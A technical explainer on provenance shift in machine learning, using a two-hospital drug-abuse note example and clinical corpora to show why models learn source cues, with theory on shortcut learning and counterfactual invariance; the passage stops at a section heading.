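# Provenance shift: how models fail when the link between data source and label changes

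## Data sources, labels and the meaning of provenance shift

Provenance shift is a change in how common each label is within each data source between a machine-learning model's training and its use. The sources may be hospitals, websites, scanners or older datasets pooled into one training set. Data from different sources usually look different, and the sources often differ in how common each label is. A model can then learn to recognise the source and predict the label from it, which works only while each source's label rates stay the same.

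In supervised learning, an algorithm uses a set of examples to find a function f that predicts a label Y (say, whether a doctor's note documents drug abuse) from an input X (the note). The ordinary training method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss function L measures the error of each prediction. The formula doesn't include the source of each example. ERM also assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they don't, a function with a low training loss may still predict poorly.

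### Two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 notes to a training set for detecting drug abuse. Hospital A selected patients at high risk, and 800 of its notes document drug abuse. Hospital B sent notes without selecting for risk, and 200 of them do. The notes also differ in ways unrelated to drugs, such as headings and abbreviations. A mention of cocaine is a label cue because it carries information about the label wherever the note was written. An abbreviation common at Hospital A is a source cue because it indicates where the note was written. ERM will use both cues, since both lower the average loss.

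Later, hospital A sends the model records for all its patients, and the share with documented drug abuse drops to 200 in 1,000. The hospital still uses the same abbreviations, so the model keeps overestimating drug abuse there. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a software library for testing models under provenance shift, uses nearly this case as its first example.

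It has a real counterpart in the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), a collection of passages about patients' lives from clinical notes. Some come from the University of Washington (UW) and Harborview medical centres, and the others from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Because hand annotation is expensive and the most important risk factors are rare, Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen (*Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning*, 2020) had an algorithm choose 71% of the training notes, favouring those likely to mention risk factors such as drug use or homelessness. They drew the development and test notes at random to approximate the true distribution.

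*The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) reports a higher chosen share for the UW training notes, 79%, which leaves roughly 60% for the MIMIC notes. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) pooled the whole corpus and counted documented drug abuse in 1,040 of 2,528 UW notes (41.1%) and 371 of 1,877 MIMIC notes (19.8%). It attributes the gap to sampling rather than to more drug abuse at one site. Sampling is probably only part of the explanation, because the algorithm favoured risky notes at both sites and the patients also differ. The MIMIC notes are discharge summaries from critical care, while the UW notes come from a collection that is mostly emergency-department notes.

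These notes could easily contain source cues. To protect patients' privacy, the UW team replaced dates and names with placeholders, and swapped the names of homeless shelters for others from a list of regional shelters. A shelter's name is therefore both a cue for the homelessness label and a fair hint about which part of the country the note is from.

### What changes and what has to stay fixed

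Write Z for the source. Provenance shift occurs when

P_train(Y|Z) ≠ P_test(Y|Z),

that is, when the probability of a label given the source differs between training and use. Tan and colleagues attach a causal graph to this, X ← Z → Y. In a causal graph an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second, so here the source influences what the input looks like and also how likely each label is. A common cause of this kind is a confounder. It makes X and Y go together even where neither affects the other. A training set in that state suffers from confounding by provenance.

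If the graph had only those two arrows, a note would carry no information about drug abuse once the hospital is known, and the task would be hopeless. X and Y must also be linked. Tan and colleagues add this link when they introduce their theorem, and allow it to run either way. In the anti-causal direction, the label causes the input, as when a patient uses drugs and the doctor writes it down. In the causal direction, the input causes the label. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) uses the anti-causal version, with arrows from both label and source to the input, and a hidden common cause of label and source.

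Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* that the inequality leaves out the distribution of X. Tan and colleagues require only that the graph stay the same, which is a weak condition because an unchanged graph just means that the same arrows exist. Hospital A could adopt a new note template in the month it starts sending all its patients, and the graph would not change.

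For the definition to do any work, P(X|Y,Z) has to stay fixed: notes about drug-using patients at hospital A must look the way they looked before, and likewise for the other three combinations of label and hospital. Bayes' rule shows what this buys. For a note x from source z,

P(Y=1|x,z) / P(Y=0|x,z) = [P(x|Y=1,z) / P(x|Y=0,z)] × [P(Y=1|z) / P(Y=0|z)].

The first bracket, the evidence in the note, stays fixed while the second, the source's base rate expressed as odds, changes. Suppose a note from hospital A has wording that is twice as likely if the patient uses drugs. During training, the odds that the patient uses drugs are 2 × 4 = 8, a probability of 89%. After the change, they are 2 × ¼ = ½, or 33%. The correct probability for the same wording at the same hospital changes only because the base rate does. If the first bracket changed as well, nobody could tell how much of a model's error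 came from the source-label link and how much from a new way of writing notes.

Sun and colleagues state this condition explicitly, as do Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. Ding's doctoral dissertation, *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (2024), has a looser version, an implicit assumption that texts remain unchanged within each source. Taken literally, this means that P(X|Z) is fixed, which is impossible if notes reflect the label at all, because fewer drug users at hospital A means fewer notes that mention drugs. The sensible reading is that P(X|Y,Z) is fixed.

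The condition is still an idealisation, even in the two-hospital story. Lybarger and colleagues report that the selection in SHAC raised the share of notes about polysubstance use and unstable housing. The drug users it picked may well be atypical. So when a hospital goes from selected patients to all patients, the content of positive notes probably changes somewhat along with the base rate. This problem doesn't arise in experiments that resample one fixed pool at random within each combination of label and source, but it often will in real deployments.

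### Measuring the link: log α

With two sources and a yes-or-no label, one number describes how strongly source and label go together:

log α = log₁₀ [ P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0) ].

A log α of zero means that both sources have the same share of positives. Hospital B is Z=1 and hospital A is Z=0. In the training data, 20% of B's notes and 80% of A's are positive, so α = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and log α ≈ −0.6. If the shares are swapped, α = 4 and log α ≈ +0.6. The last column below gives the accuracy, on 1,000 notes from each hospital, of a rule that ignores the text and answers "yes" for every note from A and "no" for every note from B.

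| Situation | Positive at A | Positive at B | Positive overall | log α | Accuracy of the crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 20% | 50% | −0.6 | 80% |
| A sends all its patients | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| Shares swapped | 20% | 80% | 50% | +0.6 | 20% |

In the bottom row, half of all notes are positive and half come from each hospital, as in training, and no new hospital has joined. P(Y), P(Z) and the set of sources are therefore unchanged, but the rule's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 20%. Someone who monitored only the overall rate of positives and the number of notes per hospital would miss the failure.

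The label rates of two sources can move in opposite directions for ordinary reasons, even if a full swap looks contrived. Tan and colleagues describe a model that detects conversations about a patient's goals of care in clinical notes. Its training notes come from palliative-care specialists, who have such conversations often, and from a random sample of emergency admissions. Later, the first source switches to screening patients at random and the rate of these conversations in its notes falls, while a wing for intensive care planning opens at the second and the rate there rises.

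The logarithm makes shifts in the two directions comparable. Ding treats α = 0.1 and α = 10 as equally far from α = 1, which is true only on a log scale. For the raw SHAC pool, with MIMIC as Z=1, the rates of 19.8% and 41.1% give log α ≈ −0.32, about half the −0.6 in the example.

Log α misses some changes in P(Y|Z). If the rate of drug abuse halved at both hospitals, to 40% and 10%, log α would still be −0.6. This can't happen when P(Y) and P(Z) stay constant, because a rise at one hospital then forces a fall at the other. With both at 50%, the two rates add up to 100% and log α determines them completely; a value of −1 means 9% and 91%. Outside that set-up, it helps to know the rates themselves. A single ratio is not enough for more than two sources or labels, so Ding proposes a statistical distance between the training and test versions of P(Y|Z), such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

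### Neighbouring kinds of shift

Several better-known shifts resemble this one. They differ in what moves and in what has to hold still.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | With the two hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(X) | The label's probability given the input | More long notes arrive, and each note means what it meant |
| Label shift | The overall label rates, P(Y) | The look of inputs with a given label | Drug abuse rises everywhere, and drug users' notes as a whole look as before |
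| Subpopulation shift, with sources as the groups | The share of each source, P(Z) | Inputs and labels within each source | B sends three times as many notes |
| Domain generalisation | The set of sources | Whatever the method assumes the sources share, often the label's probability given the input | Hospital C, absent from training, starts using the model |
| Provenance shift | The label rates within each source | The look of inputs for each pair of label and source | A stops selecting high-risk patients |

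*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard definition of label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. In its example, a pneumonia detector is used during an outbreak, when the disease is more common but its signs on an X-ray are the same. The comparison table in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* lists P(Y|X) as the fixed quantity for label shift. That is the condition for covariate shift, so readers comparing the two papers should use Lipton and colleagues' definition.

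Provenance shift breaks both conditions. Of the 1,000 positive notes in the training data, 800 are from hospital A. After the swap only 200 are, so most positive notes are now in B's style instead of A's, and P(X|Y) has changed. If a note's style reveals the hospital, P(Y|X) has changed too, as the note that went from 89% to 33% shows. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that the label-shift condition does hold if one treats the pair (Y, Z) as the label.

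Whether provenance shift counts as subpopulation shift depends on how subpopulations are defined. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, distinguishes subpopulation shift, where the test data come from the same domains as the training data but in new proportions, from domain generalisation, where the test domains are absent from training. If the domains are hospitals, provenance shift is neither. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a broader definition, in which groups can depend on an attribute, the label or both. If the groups are the four pairs of label and hospital, provenance shift is a subpopulation shift, because the test data contain the same four kinds of note in new proportions.

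Worst-group accuracy, the usual metric in this literature, is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst, so it also depends on how the groups are defined. In the training data, the crude rule is 80% accurate at each hospital, so its worst-group accuracy over sources is 80%. Its worst-group accuracy over label-source pairs is zero, because it misclassifies every drug-free patient at A.

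If P(X|Y,Z) is fixed, the notes within each label-source pair have the same distribution before and after a provenance shift, so a trained model's accuracy on each pair cannot change, apart from sampling noise. Only averages over several pairs, such as accuracy per hospital, can change. If worst-group accuracy falls steadily as log α changes, the groups must be coarser than label-source pairs.

### In what sense the correlation is spurious

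*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) defines a spurious correlation as a relationship between input and label that changes across settings like time and location. Hospital A's abbreviations fit this definition because they correlated with drug abuse in the training data but no longer did once the hospital sent everyone.

The general class is much wider and includes cases that don't need a pooled dataset. In examples from Puli and colleagues, cows stand on grass and penguins near snow, so the background predicts the animal. Directors' names predict praise in film reviews from years when their films were popular. Puli and colleagues' X-ray example comes closest to provenance, because hospitals' collection protocols leave traces in the images that are unrelated to the body but correlated with pneumonia.

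In provenance shift, unlike other shifts in this class, the factor behind the unstable relationship is the data source, which is often recorded. A photograph's background seldom is. Researchers can therefore count label rates per source and rebalance or resample by source. Puli and colleagues' formal family of distributions is also slightly narrower, because it holds P(Y) constant along with P(X|Y,Z). It includes the swapped shares but excludes hospital A's move to all its patients, which lowers the overall rate from 50% to 20%.

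"Spurious" is a slightly unfair word here, because 80% of hospital A's notes in the training data do document drug abuse, and knowing this helps in classifying an ambiguous note. Sun and colleagues compare it to interpreting a medical test, where a doctor rightly considers how common the disease is among similar patients. Relying on the base rate causes errors when it is out of date.

### Where the name comes from

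The idea predates the term "provenance shift". Virgile Landeiro and Aron Culotta published a method for text classification under "confounding bias" in 2016, and *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes its benefit as robustness when P(Y|Z) changes from training to testing. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), Landeiro and Culotta named the problem "confounding shift". It requires a variable Z that influences both X and Y, and a change in P(Y|Z).

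Z can also be a personal trait, such as gender. In their worked example, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in a training set of Twitter users smoke, but only 10% of the women among later users do. They expect such changes because small training sets can show a link by chance and because links between traits and labels drift over time. Their remedy is back-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference that averages predictions over the possible values of Z.

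Ding and colleagues applied this to data from several institutions and gave a formal account of "confounding by provenance", which members of the group had already encountered when merging different types of clinical notes. Their formula was loose, requiring only that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differ between the hospitals and, within each hospital, between training and test. They also introduced the ratio α in place of the difference of rates used by Landeiro and Culotta. Later in 2023, Ding and colleagues wrote of "provenance-related distribution shifts" and used the inequality in P(Y|Z). Ding shortened the name to "provenance shift" in the 2024 dissertation. Tan and colleagues adopted the term in 2026, added the causal graph, and classed provenance shift as a form of confounding shift.

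Confounding by provenance is a link between source and label in the training set, while provenance shift is a change in that link between training and use. Confounding does little harm as long as the label rates in each source stay the same. Provenance shift can also occur when the training set had no link between source and label, but in that case training did not reward the model for using source cues as a shortcut to the label.

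## Why a model trained to minimise average error uses the source

A link between source and label in the training data makes source cues useful for prediction. Tan and colleagues express this in a short lemma. Let S stand for the source cues in a note, meaning the parts of the input that the label doesn't affect. Then

P(Y|S) = Σ_z P(Y|Z=z) × P(Z=z|S).

A prediction from source cues alone is an average of the sources' base rates, weighted by how probable each source is given the cues. The proof takes two lines:

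1. By the law of total probability, P(Y|S) = Σ_z P(Y|Z=z, S) × P(Z=z|S).
2. Within a single source, S carries no information about the label, so P(Y|Z=z, S) = P(Y|Z=z).

Line 2 needs slightly more than the definition of S. Suppose hospital A treats most of its drug users in one ward, which has its own note template. A patient's drug use doesn't change the template, but the template predicts drug use among A's notes. The lemma then holds only if the ward, not the hospital, counts as the source. In the causal direction, the label affects no part of the input, so S must also exclude the features that cause the label.

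Provenance shift changes P(Y|Z) but not P(Z|S), as long as each hospital sends the same share of notes as before. Suppose hospitals A and B send equal numbers of notes, and an abbreviation appears in 90% of A's notes and 10% of B's. In training, 80% of A's notes and 20% of B's document drug abuse, so a note with the abbreviation documents it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the hospitals' drug abuse rates then swap, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. The abbreviation still indicates hospital A just as reliably, so the whole error comes from outdated base rates.

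The lemma covers source cues only. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for the full input x, P(Y|x) = Σ_z P(Y|x,z) × P(z|x). ERM usually minimises the log loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct label. No function of x has a lower expected log loss on the training distribution than P(Y|x), so ordinary training favours a predictor that infers the source whenever this improves its predictions.

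### A keyword against a hospital

Take the two hospitals again. In the training data, 80% of the notes from A and 20% of the notes from B document drug abuse. Suppose every note reveals its hospital, and the only label cue is a keyword that appears, at both hospitals, in 75% of the notes that document drug abuse and 25% of the others. The keyword is therefore right 75% of the time at each hospital.

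Based on the hospital alone, the odds of drug abuse are 4 to 1 in favour at A and 4 to 1 against at B. Based on the keyword alone, they are 3 to 1 in favour if it is present and 3 to 1 against if it is absent. Among notes with the same label, the keyword and the hospital are independent, so the odds multiply.

| Note | Odds of drug abuse in training | Probability | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|
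| A, keyword present | 4 × 3 = 12 | 92% | yes |
| A, keyword absent | 4 × ⅓ = 1.33 | 57% | yes |
| B, keyword present | ¼ × 3 = 0.75 | 43% | no |
| B, keyword absent | ¼ × ⅓ = 0.08 | 8% | no |

In every row, the best guess depends only on the hospital. At A, 350 of the 1,000 notes lack the keyword, but 200 of those still document drug abuse, so "yes" is the better guess even without the keyword. The best predictor for the training data is therefore the crude rule from before, which is 80% accurate in training and 20% accurate after the swap. A predictor that follows the keyword is 75% accurate both times. Compared with that predictor, the one ERM chooses is 5 points more accurate in training and 55 points less accurate after the swap.

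The hospital is still informative after the swap. With the new base rates, a predictor could answer "no" at A and "yes" at B and return to 80% accuracy. Sun and colleagues therefore re-estimate the joint distribution of label and source on the new data and keep using the source.

Now suppose the keyword is right 90% of the time, which gives odds of 9 to 1. It outweighs the hospital in every row, so the model's guesses follow the keyword and accuracy is 90% both before and after the swap. The model's probabilities, however, become less reliable after the swap.

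| Note | Model's probability | Correct probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A, keyword present | 97% | 69% |
| A, keyword absent | 31% | 3% |
| B, keyword present | 69% | 97% |
| B, keyword absent | 3% | 31% |

The model is now miscalibrated. Its probabilities differ from how often the label occurs by 28 percentage points in every row. This does harm when someone uses a threshold other than 50%. If staff review every note with a probability above 25%, they will read 740 notes from A that lack the keyword and find 20 cases of drug abuse. They will skip 260 such notes from B, of which 80 are cases.

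In training, adding the hospital to the keyword lowers the average log loss from 0.33 to 0.25, so ERM uses the hospital even though this doesn't change any decisions or the accuracy. After the swap, the predictor that uses both has a loss of 0.58, while the loss for the keyword alone is still 0.33.

### The break-even point

A predictor that always gives the hospital's old majority label, "yes" at A and "no" at B, is right for the share r of notes that still have that label. A keyword that is equally accurate for both labels keeps its accuracy c whatever the label rates are. Predicting from the hospital is therefore more accurate than using the keyword only when r > c. For the 75% keyword, this means that more than 75% of notes must still have their hospital's old majority label.

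In training r was 80%, so the source had only a small advantage over the keyword. If only hospital A changes, that advantage disappears once A's share of positive notes falls from 80% to 70%, because r is then (0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75. If both hospitals drift equally, the source and the keyword break even at log α = log₁₀(0.25/0.75) ≈ −0.48, compared with −0.60 in training. A change much smaller than a full swap therefore makes the keyword the better guide.

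Probabilities have a separate break-even point. With the 90% keyword, using the hospital lowers the log loss as long as r is above about 67%.

### Four conditions for failure

The model in the example fails because label and source are linked in training, the input reveals the source, the label cues leave the label uncertain, and the link later changes.

If source and label are not linked in the training data, every source has the same base rate. The weights in the lemma sum to one, so P(Y|S) equals P(Y), and source cues alone don't help predict the label. The source can still help a model interpret a label cue, for example when "neg" means "negative" at one hospital and "neglect" at the other. This still works under provenance shift, because the shift doesn't change how the input depends on label and source.

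If the input hides the source, P(Z|S) equals P(Z), and the lemma again gives P(Y). Hiding the source only partly can also change the model's decisions. When source cues point to the right hospital 90% of the time, they give a probability of 74% (odds of 2.8 to 1), just below the keyword's 75% (3 to 1). The source cues outweigh the keyword only if the model can recognise the hospital in more than 11 notes out of 12. Real inputs often allow that, because many weak source cues add up. Tan and colleagues cite the "Name That Dataset" experiment, which showed that a classifier could learn to tell which collection an image came from.

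Landeiro and Culotta derive a similar result for linear regression. Suppose that the label y equals β₀ + β₁x + β₂z plus noise, where x is the input and z is the source, and that z depends linearly on x with slope δ₁. If the analyst leaves z out, the coefficient of x becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term is the product of the source's link with the label (β₂) and its link with the input (δ₁), so it is zero if either link is zero.

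If the label cues leave no uncertainty, the hospital adds no information. A keyword that is always right gives infinite odds, which the hospital's 4 to 1 odds cannot change. In the example, if the keyword is less than 80% accurate, the hospital determines the predicted label when the two disagree. If the keyword is between 80% and 100% accurate, the hospital affects only the predicted probabilities. The model keeps its 5-point advantage if the link between hospital and label never changes.

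By this reasoning, a perfect label cue should make a model safe. It often doesn't.

### Why networks use the source when label cues suffice

In many tasks the input determines the label, as when the label is hair colour and the input is a photograph of a face. The best predictor for the training data then does not need a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in some settings. Yet Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that ordinary training produced models that depended on one. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature always equalled the label. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On a test set where the large feature agreed with the label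 only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than chance. If the large feature marks the source, this test is a provenance shift with a full swap.

The explanation must lie in how training chooses among functions that all fit the data. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, starts from small weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) worked out what this does in tasks designed to be easy, where the label cue is perfect and linear, and the source cue takes two values and is independent of the label cue given the label.

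The label is y = ±1. The label cue equals y, and the source cue equals By with probability p and −By otherwise. At the start, all examples have about the same loss and so affect the weights equally. The first steps therefore push the weight of the label cue by 1 and that of the source cue by pB − (1−p)B = (2p−1)B. With p = 0.8, as at the two hospitals, and B = 1, the source cue gets a push of 0.6 although it adds no information beyond the label cue. Later steps should undo this, but by then the loss is small and so are the steps. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the source cue's contribution, relative to that of the label cue, shrinks at best like 1/ln t with training time t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The upper bound also grows with ln(p/(1−p)), the log odds that the source cue agrees with the label.

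They then isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a source-like feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. To make an unbalanced set, they repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Networks trained on the unbalanced set depended more on the added feature than networks trained on the balanced set, even though the repeats contained no new images.

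The factor B matters because features differ in strength. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a linear model learned the shortcut first when the shortcut's strength times (2p−1) exceeded the strength of the label cue. With p = 0.8, a source cue has to be about 1.7 times as strong as the label cue to be learned first. Source cues in clinical notes could easily be that strong, since a template puts its headings into every section, while a doctor may mention cocaine only once.

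#### Cheap solutions and memorised exceptions

Even unlimited training wouldn't always remove the source cue. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the log loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still put every example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to fit real images from label cues alone grow with the number of images, probably because larger sets contain more unusual cases.

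When most examples follow their source's majority label, the model can fit the data with smaller weights by using the source cue. It classifies those examples with the cue and uses its other weights for the exceptions, which are the drug-free patients at hospital A and the drug users at hospital B. Let q be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. With B = 1, the source cue's weight lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1. For q = 0.04, it is at least 0.6. As q approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero and the model ignores the source.

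In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the model fitted the exceptions by memorising their noise. Weights matched to the noise of a few exceptions raise those examples' margins in proportion to the number of noise features, d, but disturb the other examples only in proportion to √d. With enough noise features, the model can therefore fit the data with smaller weights by combining the large shortcut with memorised noise than by using the perfect feature. The training loss on the exceptions approached zero, but accuracy on new exceptions was about 30%. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so the failure doesn't require an excess of parameters.

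Puli and colleagues conclude that max-margin training is unsuitable for such tasks and prove that a linear model with equal margins on all examples would use only the perfect feature. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) object that large margins can't be the only cause. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, such as drug users at hospital A. The networks learn directions associated with larger clusters faster, and those directions keep more influence after training. For clusters at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with share π of the data gets weight π/(v + π), where v is the average variance within clusters. At v = 0.5, a cluster with 40% of the data gets a weight of 0.44 and one with 10% gets 0.17. At v = 0, both get 1. Lim and colleagues show that this imbalance remains under a strong penalty on large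 outputs.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Puli and colleagues assume a feature that equals the label exactly, so a model can give every example the same margin. Lim and colleagues assume scatter within each cluster, so no linear function can achieve equal margins. Clinical notes vary in wording, so they look more like the scattered case.

#### Easy features and deeper networks

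How easily a network can extract a feature can matter more than how accurately the feature predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties availability and predictivity in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data from two features and compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a less accurate feature can be optimal. When one feature was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the less accurate one was 64 times as large, networks relied on the less accurate one more than the optimal classifier did. Adding layers increased this over-reliance. Availability also affected networks trained on images, which favoured the feature shown as the larger object.

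Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' finding that linear models fail, but differences in set-up probably explain the discrepancy. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples whose inputs contained only the two features, so there was no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions, and neither feature predicted the label perfectly. A linear model is vulnerable when it can separate the classes in several ways and the easiest way relies on the source, whereas a nonlinear network can be biased even without those conditions.

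### Whether more training or more data helps

The source cue's head start may not last. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small nonlinear network with a harder label cue. The label is 1 exactly when two input values differ, so neither value is informative by itself. A third value equals the label except in a fraction of examples. The network learns this shortcut first, exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, it keeps using the shortcut and gets nearly all of them wrong, even with roughly as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

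"Rare enough" here means that λ shrinks towards zero as the number of input values grows. The two hospitals, with λ = 0.2, are far from this condition, and so are most pooled datasets. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified one-neuron model instead of a full proof. In that model, the shortcut's contribution settles at ln((1−λ)/λ). For the hospitals this is ln 4, which equals the log odds that the lemma assigns to a known source.

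The reason the network settles on predicting from the hospital's base rate also explains how it can recover. Under log loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At first that is 50% for every note, so the ordinary notes outweigh the exceptions by 0.8 × 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.5. Once the model predicts from the base rate, the two groups have equal influence, 0.8 × 0.2 for the ordinary notes and 0.2 × 0.8 for the exceptions. Their effects on the source cue cancel, but both still strengthen the label cue. In the simplified model, the label cue grows about five times as fast at λ = 0.2 as at λ = 0.01. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a saturated shortcut gives the exceptions more relative influence. In the simulations, the network carried the true rule in some neurons but kept the source cue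 in others.

The order in which a model learns patterns also depends on the optimiser. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), gradient descent in two-layer linear networks learns the strongest patterns in the data first, then the weaker ones one at a time. An idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, does not follow this order. That might help a model learn rare combinations of label and source, but the weaker patterns can be source cues as easily as label cues.

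More data can make a model either start or stop relying on the source. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. The best model minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to encode the labels with its help. The first number is fixed for a given model, while the second grows with every example. If the source cue is simple and the label cue is complex but more accurate, the best model uses the source cue on a small dataset and the label cue on a larger one. The reverse happens when recognising the source is the complex part and adds accuracy, because the model then uses the source only once the dataset is large enough.

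Experiments tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with an unreliable colour and source-specific watermarks added. Networks switched features at about the dataset sizes the theory predicted (correlation 0.976). In the watermark experiment, reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks.

The hospital example belongs to the watermark case. Using the hospital in addition to the 75% keyword saves 0.21 bits per note. If describing the hospitals' styles takes an extra 200 bits, the total saving exceeds that after about 940 notes. With the 90% keyword, the saving is 0.10 bits per note, so this takes about 1,900 notes. A better label cue delays the use of the source, but as long as the cue leaves some uncertainty, the model will use the source once it has enough data from the same two hospitals.

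## Theorems on counterfactual invariance and what they require

Neither a good label cue nor more data reliably stops a model from using the source, so a robust model has to meet a further requirement. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) takes its requirement from stress testing, where a tester changes a part of the input that shouldn't matter and checks whether the prediction changes. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a comedy actor's name with a romance actor's in a film review changes the star rating that a model predicts.

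Let X(z) be the input that one would have seen had the source been z, with everything else left alone. Veitch and colleagues call f counterfactually invariant to Z when its output is the same whichever source the input came from:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. At the two hospitals, X(A) is the note a patient would get at A, and X(B) is the note the same patient would get at B. An invariant model gives both notes the same score. In ordinary data each patient has only one of the two notes, so nobody can check the definition directly.

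Veitch and colleagues warn against treating Z as a label for the domain. In provenance shift, the domains are training and deployment. Both contain notes from every hospital, so Z can represent the hospital.

### Splitting the input

To get something measurable, Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts by their causal relations to the source and the label. The first part, written W here, is everything the source doesn't affect. A mention of cocaine belongs to W if doctors at both hospitals would write it. The second part, which includes headings and local abbreviations, has no causal connection with the label, though the source may affect it. The third part involves both the source and the label. An example is the abbreviation "neg", which means different things at the two hospitals.

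A theorem establishes that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends on W alone, and that such a W exists whenever the sources form a discrete set. An invariant predictor's output therefore has every independence that W has. Those independences depend on the causal direction and on how source and label came to be linked.

Source and label can be linked in two ways without the source causing the label. Under confounding, an unobserved common cause influences both. Under selection, whether an example enters the dataset depends on its label and source, as when hospital A sends mostly notes about drug users. Veitch and colleagues derive three conditions, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

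| Causal direction | Origin of the source-label link | Condition an invariant predictor must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Input causes label | Common cause, no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Input causes label | Selection, no common cause, and a purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

"Purely spurious" means that once W and the source are known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label.

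In the first row, W is connected to the source only through the label. Drug users are more common at hospital A, so mentions of cocaine are too, but among drug users the mentions are equally common at both hospitals. In the second row, W and the common cause independently influence the label. Two independent causes become dependent among cases with the same effect. For example, among reviews that readers found helpful, those whose readers were not generous are more likely to be well written. W is therefore independent of the source overall, but usually not among examples with the same label. In the third row, the selection rule makes W depend on the source only through the label, so the two are independent among examples with the same label.

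Fairness researchers use the same two conditions, with a trait such as sex in place of the source. They call f(X) ⊥ Z "demographic parity" or "independence", and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y "equalised odds" or "separation".

### Independence without invariance

A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy the independence condition, but a predictor that satisfies it can be far from invariant, because the condition only compares distributions, while invariance concerns individual examples. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which Z is a fair coin flip, a second fair coin is flipped independently, and the output is 1 exactly when the coins differ. The output is 1 half the time for either value of Z, so it is independent of Z, but changing Z with the second coin fixed always changes the output.

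Suppose half the doctors at each of two hospitals, A and B, write the headings in their notes in capitals, and every doctor would do the opposite at the other hospital. A model that looks only at capitals flags the same share of notes at A and B, but it would have made the opposite decision on every note if the same doctor had written it at the other hospital. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a yes-or-no predictor, no set of independence conditions bounds how often the prediction would stay the same.

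A second result is more pessimistic. If all variables are discrete, then in almost every causal model the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. If the source affects every variable, only constant predictions are invariant. This would be a problem for clinical notes, since a template can shift the position of every word.

"Almost every" allows exceptions, though, and text may be one. In an example from the same paper, one source adds 2 to a number that is otherwise 0 or 1. This changes the number but not whether it is odd or even. A template that adds a heading and leaves the doctor's sentences intact is similar. If doctors at the two hospitals also describe drug use differently, there may be no exact W to recover.

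### A direct proof that the risk stays constant

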